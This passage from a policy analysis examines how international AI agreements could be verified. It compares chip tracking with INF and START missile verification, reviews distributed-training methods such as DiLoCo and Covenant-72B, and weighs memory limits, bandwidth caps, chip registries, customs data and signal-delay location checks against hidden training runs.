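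Tracking chips matters more when data centres are small and movable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, calculating that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip tracking to work in principle at any cluster size, because the verifier follows each chip individually. But they note that chips are easier to divert in transit when an evader needs fewer of them. Filling one container takes about 100 chips, which cost roughly $3 million at the MIRI draft's 2025 price.

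*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It says a verifier must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. A fleet of 100 containers would count as such a collection, but a single container is well below that scale.

Transport records and insiders matter more when the equipment moves. A fleet needs drivers, technicians and landowners in many places, and any of them might report it. But a claim about a movable facility is hard to disprove, because inspectors who find an empty site can't tell whether the report was false or the facility was recently moved. The best-known example is the false reports of Iraqi mobile laboratories before the 2003 war.

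### How treaties dealt with mobile missiles

Arms-control negotiators had already faced weapons that were hard to find and easy to move. The Soviet SS-20, a nuclear missile carried on a vehicle, was "capable of being concealed and rapidly redeployed", according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. In the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

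The INF Treaty restricted where a missile could be until it was destroyed. The text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines "transit" as a movement between declared facilities or deployment areas, of which the owner has notified the other side. A missile found outside those places and not in transit was therefore evidence of a violation. Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice. The United States also kept a permanent team at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union kept one at a factory in Magna, Utah.

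The inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that had the same first stage but was allowed by the treaty. They did this by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

START, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles without banning them, so the two sides had to count what remained. The US State Department's *Treaty Articles* set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads, with no more than 1,100 on mobile launchers. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, the owner reported this identifier and the coordinates of the facilities concerned when the missile's status or location changed. Road-mobile launchers could make routine movements only within deployment areas of limited size, and one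 side could ask the other to display its launchers in the open. But a country could suspend its notifications during an operational dispersal, when it sent its launchers out from their bases.

These arrangements ended for political reasons. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile, and New START, a later successor to START, expired in February 2026, as Global Security Review notes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls INF verification "extremely intrusive", argues that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, and expects the same for AI.

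### What carries over to chips

Of the methods used to verify missile limits, factory monitoring is the best suited to containerised data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could tag and count each chip as it left the plant, much as inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. The tags would feed a registry of who holds each chip and where. Owners of containerised data centres could report every move in advance, and a tagged chip found away from its reported location would be evidence of a breach. An agreement could also ban movable AI units altogether, so that any unit inspectors found would be a breach.

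Overhead surveillance would work much less well for data centres in shipping containers than it did for mobile missile launchers. A missile launcher is a large and unusual vehicle, and analysts knew roughly where to look for it. There are tens of millions of shipping containers in the world, in ports, factories and farmyards, and from outside a container of AI servers can look like any of them, so asking a country to display its containers in the open would achieve very little. Chips also don't emit neutrons that an inspector could detect from outside, so the inspector would usually have to open the container.

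The INF Treaty also banned flight tests, which other countries could watch for. An evader can test and use hidden chips without anything as visible happening outside the container.

The INF parties destroyed only 2,692 missiles, whereas manufacturers have already produced about 20 million advanced AI chips. If one chip in 200,000 were unaccounted for, the 100 missing chips would be enough to fill a container. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly one million chips may have no traceable owner, which would be enough to fill 10,000 containers. Nobody has evidence that these chips are hidden, but tagging new chips would not help locate them.

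## Training one model across many small sites

The calculation that 100 containers could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 129 days assumed that joining them into one training run wastes no computing. In practice it wastes some, and the more it wastes, the more hidden sites an evader would need. Distributed training means training one model on nodes at separate sites, which exchange updates over ordinary network links. A node is a self-contained group of chips at one site. Until recently, most developers considered home or office internet lines far too slow for this, but methods published since 2023 send much less data between nodes.

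### Why training normally needs fast links

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how every parameter should change to predict that text better. This list of changes, called the gradient, has one entry for every parameter. Under the usual method, data parallelism, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different batches. The groups must average their gradients before starting the next step. Chips in a large data centre average gradients several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025).

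At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a model with 72.7 billion parameters takes up 145 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, standard in modern data centres, can send it in about three seconds. An ordinary line that uploads 110 megabits per second (Mbps) would need almost three hours, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

Models too big for one machine create more traffic because engineers split their layers across several machines (pipeline parallelism), and each stage sends its intermediate results, or activations, to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put this traffic at hundreds of megabits for every small batch of text. They add that conventional training software expects a fixed set of machines, so if one disappears, the whole run stops and has to restart from the last saved copy.

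### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and this difference is its update.
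4. The nodes average their updates, apply the result to the shared parameters and begin the next round.

In the last step, the nodes treat the average as a gradient and carry over some momentum from earlier rounds, which produced much better models than plain averaging. If H is 30, the nodes communicate once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of 30.

The original method sent each update in one burst while the chips waited. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. The nodes still have to keep in step, so one slow or broken node can hold up the rest.

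The version from April 2026 removes that requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which no node waits for another. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever nodes have reported. It gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text, merges the fragments and sends the result back.

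*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method that matched conventional training on standard tests, using eight nodes and models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulated system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the method kept 88% of computing time useful, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken machines. Douillard also estimates from a simulation that eight data centres would need links of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

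In its largest real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. These links connect large data centres and are 20 to 50 times faster than a 100 Mbps line, so the test is weak evidence about small sites with ordinary connections.

A run using this method can continue after losing a node, so closing one site would not end it. While a container was being moved, the run would lose only that container's share of the work. Nodes can also use different chips, and one experiment combined two generations of Google's. The slowest nodes were 18% slower than the fastest, but the model was about as good as one from a run that waited for every node. Older chips that a verifier has failed to trace could therefore still contribute.

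Researchers are still working on the communication problem. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still needing a lot of bandwidth and proposes letting the copies of the model agree only approximately. It tests this on models of up to about a billion parameters.

### The largest public runs

The biggest well-documented training run over the internet, for the model Covenant-72B, used 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, which meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a generation newer than the H100. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with up to 20 active at a time.

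A common formula for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is also the figure that Rahman (2026) gives in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A public project with volunteers has therefore done about half the computing that the MIRI draft treaty would ban. Its nodes would have been slightly too large to escape registration under that draft. At the speeds Rahman lists for Nvidia's B200 generation, eight chips come to about 18 H100-equivalents, and the limit is 16.

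Participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to two bits, and carried the rest over to the next round. This made the updates 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

That timing is hard to reconcile with the stated line speeds of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them, or 38 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Perhaps much of the downloading happened during the computing phase, or the lines were faster than stated. Otherwise, the chips were computing only about two-thirds of the time.

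The finished model is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as much text, and the two projects used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

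Avraham and colleagues worked with much smaller machines. In a run reported in July 2026, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards connected over the internet, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The team divided the model into seven stages, so that no participant held all of it, and compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the system did 63% as much training as a central cluster of H100s.

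By the same formula, this run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft would require monitoring. The run was small, but it mostly used consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten left out of their assessment.

The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record. In a press release, it claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. A parameter count doesn't measure how much training the model received. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the result.

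### Rahman's estimate for a hidden run

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how far a well-funded developer could get while keeping every node below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated nodes have 100 Mbps connections and run for up to 740 days, a maximum Rahman derives from how quickly hardware, software and budgets would improve under a treaty.

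The main output is local-equivalent compute, the amount of computing that a single conventional cluster would need to make the same training progress:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

The efficiency η is a number between 0 and 1. It is the product of up to four factors.

- **Infrequent syncing:** the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman models this factor as 1 − α × log10(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so syncing every 50 steps gives about 0.91.
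- **Compression:** a compressed update is slightly inaccurate. Based on Covenant-72B, Rahman uses 0.99 for a 150-fold reduction.
- **Diverging copies:** copies trained on different text find different solutions, and the average of many solutions can be worse than each of them. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and causes most of the loss.
- **Split models:** if a group of nodes shares one copy of the model, they have to compress the activations they send each other. This factor applies only to such groups.

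The smallest case has two nodes of 16 H100s each, which train a model of 91 billion parameters and sync every 18 steps. Rahman puts its efficiency at 0.80 and its local-equivalent compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

The result can be checked by hand. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Rahman assumes 8-bit training. At full speed, the two nodes could perform

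2 × 3.17 × 10^16 operations a second × 740 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The chips actually perform 1.3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.6 × 10^24, operations. They therefore run at about 40% of their top speed. That is about 80% of their 16-bit speed, so the result depends on the 8-bit assumption. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit speed, an evader would need three or four nodes.

The 10^24 threshold is a fairly easy test of distributed training, because a single node under the limit would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in the same time. The larger cases are much harder tests.

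| Target (local-equivalent FLOP) | Nodes | Efficiency η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft ban, 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
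| California SB 53, 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover chips, servers and cluster equipment, but not electricity, premises or staff. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed limit on cluster size. Spending money this way would make little sense today, but it would make more sense under a ban.

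A distributed run crosses a threshold sooner if the regulator counts total operations instead of local-equivalent compute. In the 10^25 case, each node performs about 8 × 10^23 operations over 740 days, so about 13 nodes would cross the EU's threshold on total operations. The run needs the other 21 nodes to make up for the efficiency lost by spreading it out.

### Crossing a threshold and getting a better model

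The table's fourth column shows what the evader gets for the money. A small node can hold only a small model, and training it further eventually brings little improvement. Rahman adjusts for this by estimating how much computing a single cluster would need to reach the same quality with the best model size.

On this measure, returns fall off quickly. Going from 34 nodes to 101 triples the cost but raises quality-adjusted compute by only about a fifth. The 10^26 case costs over 120 times as much as the 10^25 case and yields only about three times the quality-adjusted compute. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets a model roughly comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

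Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh in some cases, because developers often train a small model for longer than looks optimal to make it cheaper to run afterwards. This argument holds for moderate overtraining, but Rahman's 10^26 case overtrains by a factor of 51.

In the 10^26 case, the published figures imply that the chips run at about 3% of their top speed. The efficiency of 0.39 applies only to the operations they complete. The nodes work in pairs, with each pair sharing one copy of the model, and the chips are probably slow because the two nodes in each pair have to wait for each other's data over a 100 Mbps line. Rahman says costs would rise much less steeply if the nodes could be larger.

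On the same assumptions, a single cluster of about 2,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 740 days. It would cost about $100 million and draw roughly 2 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre. Spreading the run over 4,706 sites costs about 38 times as much. Unless the verifier has some other way of finding a 2-megawatt site, an evader is more likely to use one medium-sized undeclared site than thousands of tiny ones.

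### How far the simulation goes beyond the evidence

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the nearest real case, used about 1/200 as much computing as the 10^26 run.

The extrapolation is least reliable for diverging copies, the factor that reduces quality-adjusted compute the most. No published experiment has tested hundreds of copies that drift apart and then average their updates. The estimates for split models are also uncertain. With a model split over eight stages, pessimistic values for the activation penalty would cut quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes by 49%.

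Rahman also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web, according to the paper. Covenant-72B used 1.1 trillion. An evader without enough text would have to reuse it, which helps less each time.

Other assumptions may underestimate the evader. Before Covenant-72B, Rahman's simulator assumed that updates could be compressed 16-fold. Covenant compressed them 146-fold with little apparent loss of quality. *Agora*, which appeared two months after Rahman's paper, reported 63% efficiency with a model split over seven stages, far higher than in the simulated split-model runs. If the technique also works for models 20 times larger, the $3.8 billion estimate is much too high.

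I would put most weight on the cost estimates in the lower rows. Covenant-72B has come close to 10^24 FLOP in practice, while the cases at 10^25 FLOP and above depend on a model of behaviour that nobody has observed.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the computing used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year and that such training is technically feasible at the frontier, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. This last finding offers a verifier limited reassurance, because it concerns projects that have to attract chips from many owners, whereas a state or a rich company could buy them.

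Recent runs suggest slower growth than 20-fold a year. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in late 2024, used a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about 15 months later, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, public runs would pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, compared with spring 2027 at 20-fold a year.

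Companies may also spread training over several sites for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw around 800 megawatts, so they would be easy to find by satellite. Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

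*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for controlling chips, cites the most sceptical view. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. The survey warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Rahman's figures support a narrower worry, since runs just above a low threshold are already cheap to spread out but frontier runs are still very expensive to spread out.

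### A limit on memory

The MIRI draft already covered distributed training, because it defined a cluster as any chips that share a building, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any home connection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a ban of this kind is hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

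MIRI therefore added a memory limit. A cluster must now be registered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in speed or 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This is the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip, and it determines how large a model the node can hold.

Speed alone is a poor measure because some chips have more memory for their speed than others. Fifty A100s, an older Nvidia chip, are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the old definition, such a node could hold a model of about 240 billion parameters without being registered. The new limit reduces that to about 91 billion, so an evader has to overtrain a small model or split a larger one between nodes, and both waste computation.

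Rahman and MIRI agree that the limit would force an evader to use about five times as many nodes, but they differ on how much it would raise costs. Rahman's paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model. MIRI's blog post, which summarized the same research a month earlier, says the cost of a frontier-scale model would nearly double. The difference in model size might explain part of the gap, which neither text discusses.

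The new limit would not affect several of the cheapest evasions. In Rahman's table, the cases at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the limit applies only above that figure. The $1.6 million run that breaks MIRI's own ban would therefore cost the same as before. The limit would affect runs in the middle of the range, where the cheapest nodes have more memory.

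The limit would at least burden few other people. A standard eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit, and research workstations have less. Rendering farms mostly use another type of memory that doesn't count toward the limit.

### Bandwidth caps

Distributed training depends on the network, so a government might try to restrict the network. Rahman estimates the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP at different connection speeds.

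| Connection | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| Chinese average (207 Mbps down, 47 up) | 38 | $34 million |
| US average (310 Mbps down, 57 up) | 34 | $31 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million |

Network delay makes almost no difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel between sites. But at the bottom of the table, cutting the speed of every connection from 100 to 10 Mbps would make the run about 90 times as expensive.

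To have that effect, though, a cap would have to apply to almost everybody. A node holds several hundred thousand dollars' worth of hardware, so its owner could easily afford a better line, and there are too many broadband customers to check each one. Limiting all of them to a fraction of today's speed would be politically very hard. Rahman doesn't recommend the measure, rating it highly effective against companies and criminal groups but weak against states, with an extreme burden on everyone else.

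Low-communication training also weakens limits on the links between chips inside data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call the value of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

### Monitoring internet traffic

Instead of restricting connections, a verifier could look for the traffic of a training run. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider can see how much data moves, when, and between which addresses, but can't read it. Rahman calculates that a run above 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 Mbps per node, which is below the average American upload speed. Exchanges can also be infrequent, as with INTELLECT-1, whose nodes synced only once every 38 minutes. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very weak against both states and other actors, but calls for more research.

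Small nodes are less ordinary than the comparison with household connections suggests, because households rarely use their full upload speed. A line carrying 40 Mbps around the clock would move about 13 terabytes a month, far more than a typical home does. A provider might notice this on a residential street, but much less easily at a business address, where cameras, backups and file servers also send data all day. Even from an unusual total, the provider could tell only that the customer uses the internet heavily.

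A developer might also rent computing from several cloud companies, dividing a training run so that each company's part falls below the reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) warns of this "compute structuring", named after the financial practice of splitting up payments to avoid reports to the authorities. Cloud companies are better placed than internet providers to spot it, since they know their customers and can see which outside addresses a group of rented chips contacts. But each company sees only its own part, so they would have to share information with each other or with the regulator.

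Rahman recommends relying instead on a chip registry, rewards for insiders, the memory limit and challenge inspections. The inefficiency of distributed training helps the registry because an evader has to keep more chips out of the records. The 10^26 run in Rahman's table needs about 75,000 chips, compared with about 2,000 in a single cluster.

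## Counting chips from factory to data centre

Satellites and electricity meters would miss nearly all of the small sites in Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run, but each of its roughly 75,000 chips came out of a factory that kept a record of making it. Chip accounting starts from that record and works out a balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips of one type. Owners have proved that they destroyed 20,000, and inspectors have counted 950,000 at declared sites. The other 30,000 are missing, whether they are in a cavern, in shipping containers or in a warehouse waiting for a buyer. Moving a cluster underground or splitting it between addresses doesn't change that number. An evader can change it only by falsifying the records, for example by under-reporting production or claiming that working chips were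 scrapped.

The balance puts a ceiling on hidden capacity, but it doesn't show where the missing chips are, who owns them or whether anyone is using them. A balance close to zero would mean that there was little left to find, whereas a search may find nothing because it covered the wrong places.

### Where production can be counted

Each stage in making an advanced AI chip gives the verifier something to count.

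| Stage | Who does it | What a verifier could count |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns | ASML | Machines, and the factories that hold them |
| Advanced logic, the processors themselves | TSMC, for almost all of them | Silicon wafers and the working processors cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer |
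| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips |

Packaging is the most useful stage for counting chips, because a processor and its memory become a working AI chip only at that stage. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or with a comparable share of working units.

The verifier can also check one stage against another. An H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a plant that received five million stacks can't have made more than a million H100s. If it reported 900,000, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. They would also have to monitor rejected chips, since a plant that overstated its failure rate could set working chips aside.

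In addition to the tracking, Koopmanschap and Barten would have governments normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the agreement, and would require a factory to stop production if inspectors couldn't follow its output. They think this would be enough today, partly because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. A lower compute threshold would make secret factories more practical, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres a verifier would then be looking for.

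TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch and two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not put inspectors in their factories.

### A registry and the records that check it

A chip registry extends the count from the factory to the data centre. Researchers first proposed one in 2023 to enforce export controls, according to Rahman, with mandatory reports whenever a chip changes hands or goes out of service. It could work like this:

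1. The packaging plant enters each finished chip under its own number.
2. The server maker records which chips it put into which server.
3. The buyer confirms delivery and gives the address.
4. The owner reports every later sale or move.
5. When a chip fails, an inspector confirms that the owner has destroyed it.

The middle steps matter because chips spend a long time between factory and data centre. Nvidia often delivers chips to server assemblers, and the company that will run them receives them later. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming a three-month delay before sold chips start running, it estimates that only 16 million were operating. By these estimates, a fifth of all the AI computing power sold was in assembly plants, lorries, warehouses or unfinished data centres.

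Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 1% of a site's registry entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But sampling from the registry can't find a chip that nobody entered.

Serial numbers alone are poor evidence that a chip is where the registry lists it. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that Nvidia chip smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. An inspector reading labels would have counted the missing servers as present.

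A verifier can check customs data without relying on the chips' owner. A shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export from one and an import into the other. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 a chip, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s.

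Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it. Countries usually record imports by where goods were made and exports by where the seller says they are going, so lawful trade through a third country can also produce a mismatch. Customs data also omits any chip that never crosses a border.

A registry would need to list a responsible company for every address, and public sources often don't name one. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the figures were 48% of projects and 25% of investment. Host governments could presumably find out more by asking. US companies ran 48% of the total by investment,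 so the US government could ask them for records of many foreign sites.

### What the public figures trace

No international registry of AI chips exists, so the best public information comes from Epoch AI, which reconstructs sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten take their total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from this reconstruction. Of these, 15.7 million have a named corporate owner. The other 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million that Epoch assigns to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by others.

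Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million out of 20.2 million. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents and not individual chips, because the total matches Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents sold and the owners' holdings add up in the same unit. Epoch also estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had 852,000 H100-equivalents and xAI had about 550,000, which brings the total for the seven companies to 15.7 million.

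A registry lists physical chips, so its count can differ from a total given in H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are each worth about 2.5 H100s, so 30,000 of them could replace the 75,000 H100s in Rahman's largest case.

The total is also out of date. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

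Outsiders may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location. Many of the 3.36 million in the "other" group have fairly ordinary owners. Epoch thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold most of the Nvidia chips in that group, and Tesla has reported owning 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace much of the remainder, so they put the number with no known owner at roughly a million.

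Some recorded owners may no longer have their chips. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so the sales record would show a lawful buyer outside China.

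### The error budget

One per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, more than two and a half times as many as Rahman's largest case needs. The smaller cases require much more accurate accounting.

| Hidden effort | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, spread over small sites | 75,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 10^26 FLOP in one cluster over 740 days | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
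| 10^25 FLOP, spread over small sites | 540 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP, spread over small sites | 32 | 1 in 630,000 |

Public estimates are much less accurate than this. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two. Its range for CoreWeave is much narrower, at 811,000 to 866,000, because the company publishes chip counts and power capacity. But even that range is 55,000 wide, which is most of what Rahman's largest case needs.

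A verifier with access to the manufacturers' books would do much better, but some errors arise after the sale. Epoch does not subtract retired chips because it expects them to make little difference to the total. That is reasonable for estimating a trend in world computing power, but retired chips matter more in a balance. If owners had scrapped 1% of the stock, or 200,000 chips, without keeping proof, the verifier could not distinguish those chips from hidden ones.

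Chips made before a registry begins are the weak point in the count. The verifier would have to work out who bought each one, whether it had been resold and whether it still worked, often relying on companies that had no duty to keep such records. The registry can track each new chip from the day the factory finishes it, and the verifier can investigate any gap while the records are recent.

If a registry had begun in January 2026, it would cover about 30 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of the year. The 20 million sold earlier would still need tracing, and if 1% of them went missing, those would provide enough compute for any case in the table. At current growth, each year of delay multiplies the stock sold before the registry starts by about 2.5.

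### A comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use almost the same balance. At each plant, they add the material received to the opening stock, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with measurements accurate to within 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs.

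The error is this large because plutonium in such a plant is dissolved in liquids or spread through powders, and some sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Sealed fuel assemblies are much easier to account for, because inspectors can count them one by one and expect the total to match the records exactly.

Chips in a registry could be counted one by one, like nuclear fuel assemblies. The older stock is closer to plutonium in solution, which has to be estimated, since the public totals come from dividing revenue by average prices. Nuclear inspectors supplement their accounts with seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved material between counts. An error in the opening count would matter less over time for chips than for plutonium, because AI hardware generally lasts for several years, whereas plutonium's main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years.

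### Checking location by signal delay

Chips could also help to confirm their own entries in the registry. Rahman describes a 2024 proposal by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that uses the speed of light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

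A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to 100 kilometres if the signal travels by fibre. An evader can delay the reply, making the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. The check fails if somebody extracts the key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device near the server could then reply in its place.

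Internet routes are rarely straight, and signing adds to the round-trip time. A round trip of ten milliseconds shows only that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres by fibre, which is enough to show that a chip in Texas has not gone to China. Even the 100-kilometre limit covers an area about the size of Belgium. The check can't distinguish a declared building from an undeclared one across town, so it is more useful for enforcing export controls than for finding chips that a state has hidden at home.

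Rahman is more optimistic, arguing that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training because the authorities could track down the nodes. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning too. But chips in transit or storage can't reply either, and by Epoch's figures they made up a fifth of the stock at the end of 2025. Missing replies would therefore be a useful warning only if the registry already showed which chips should be switched on.

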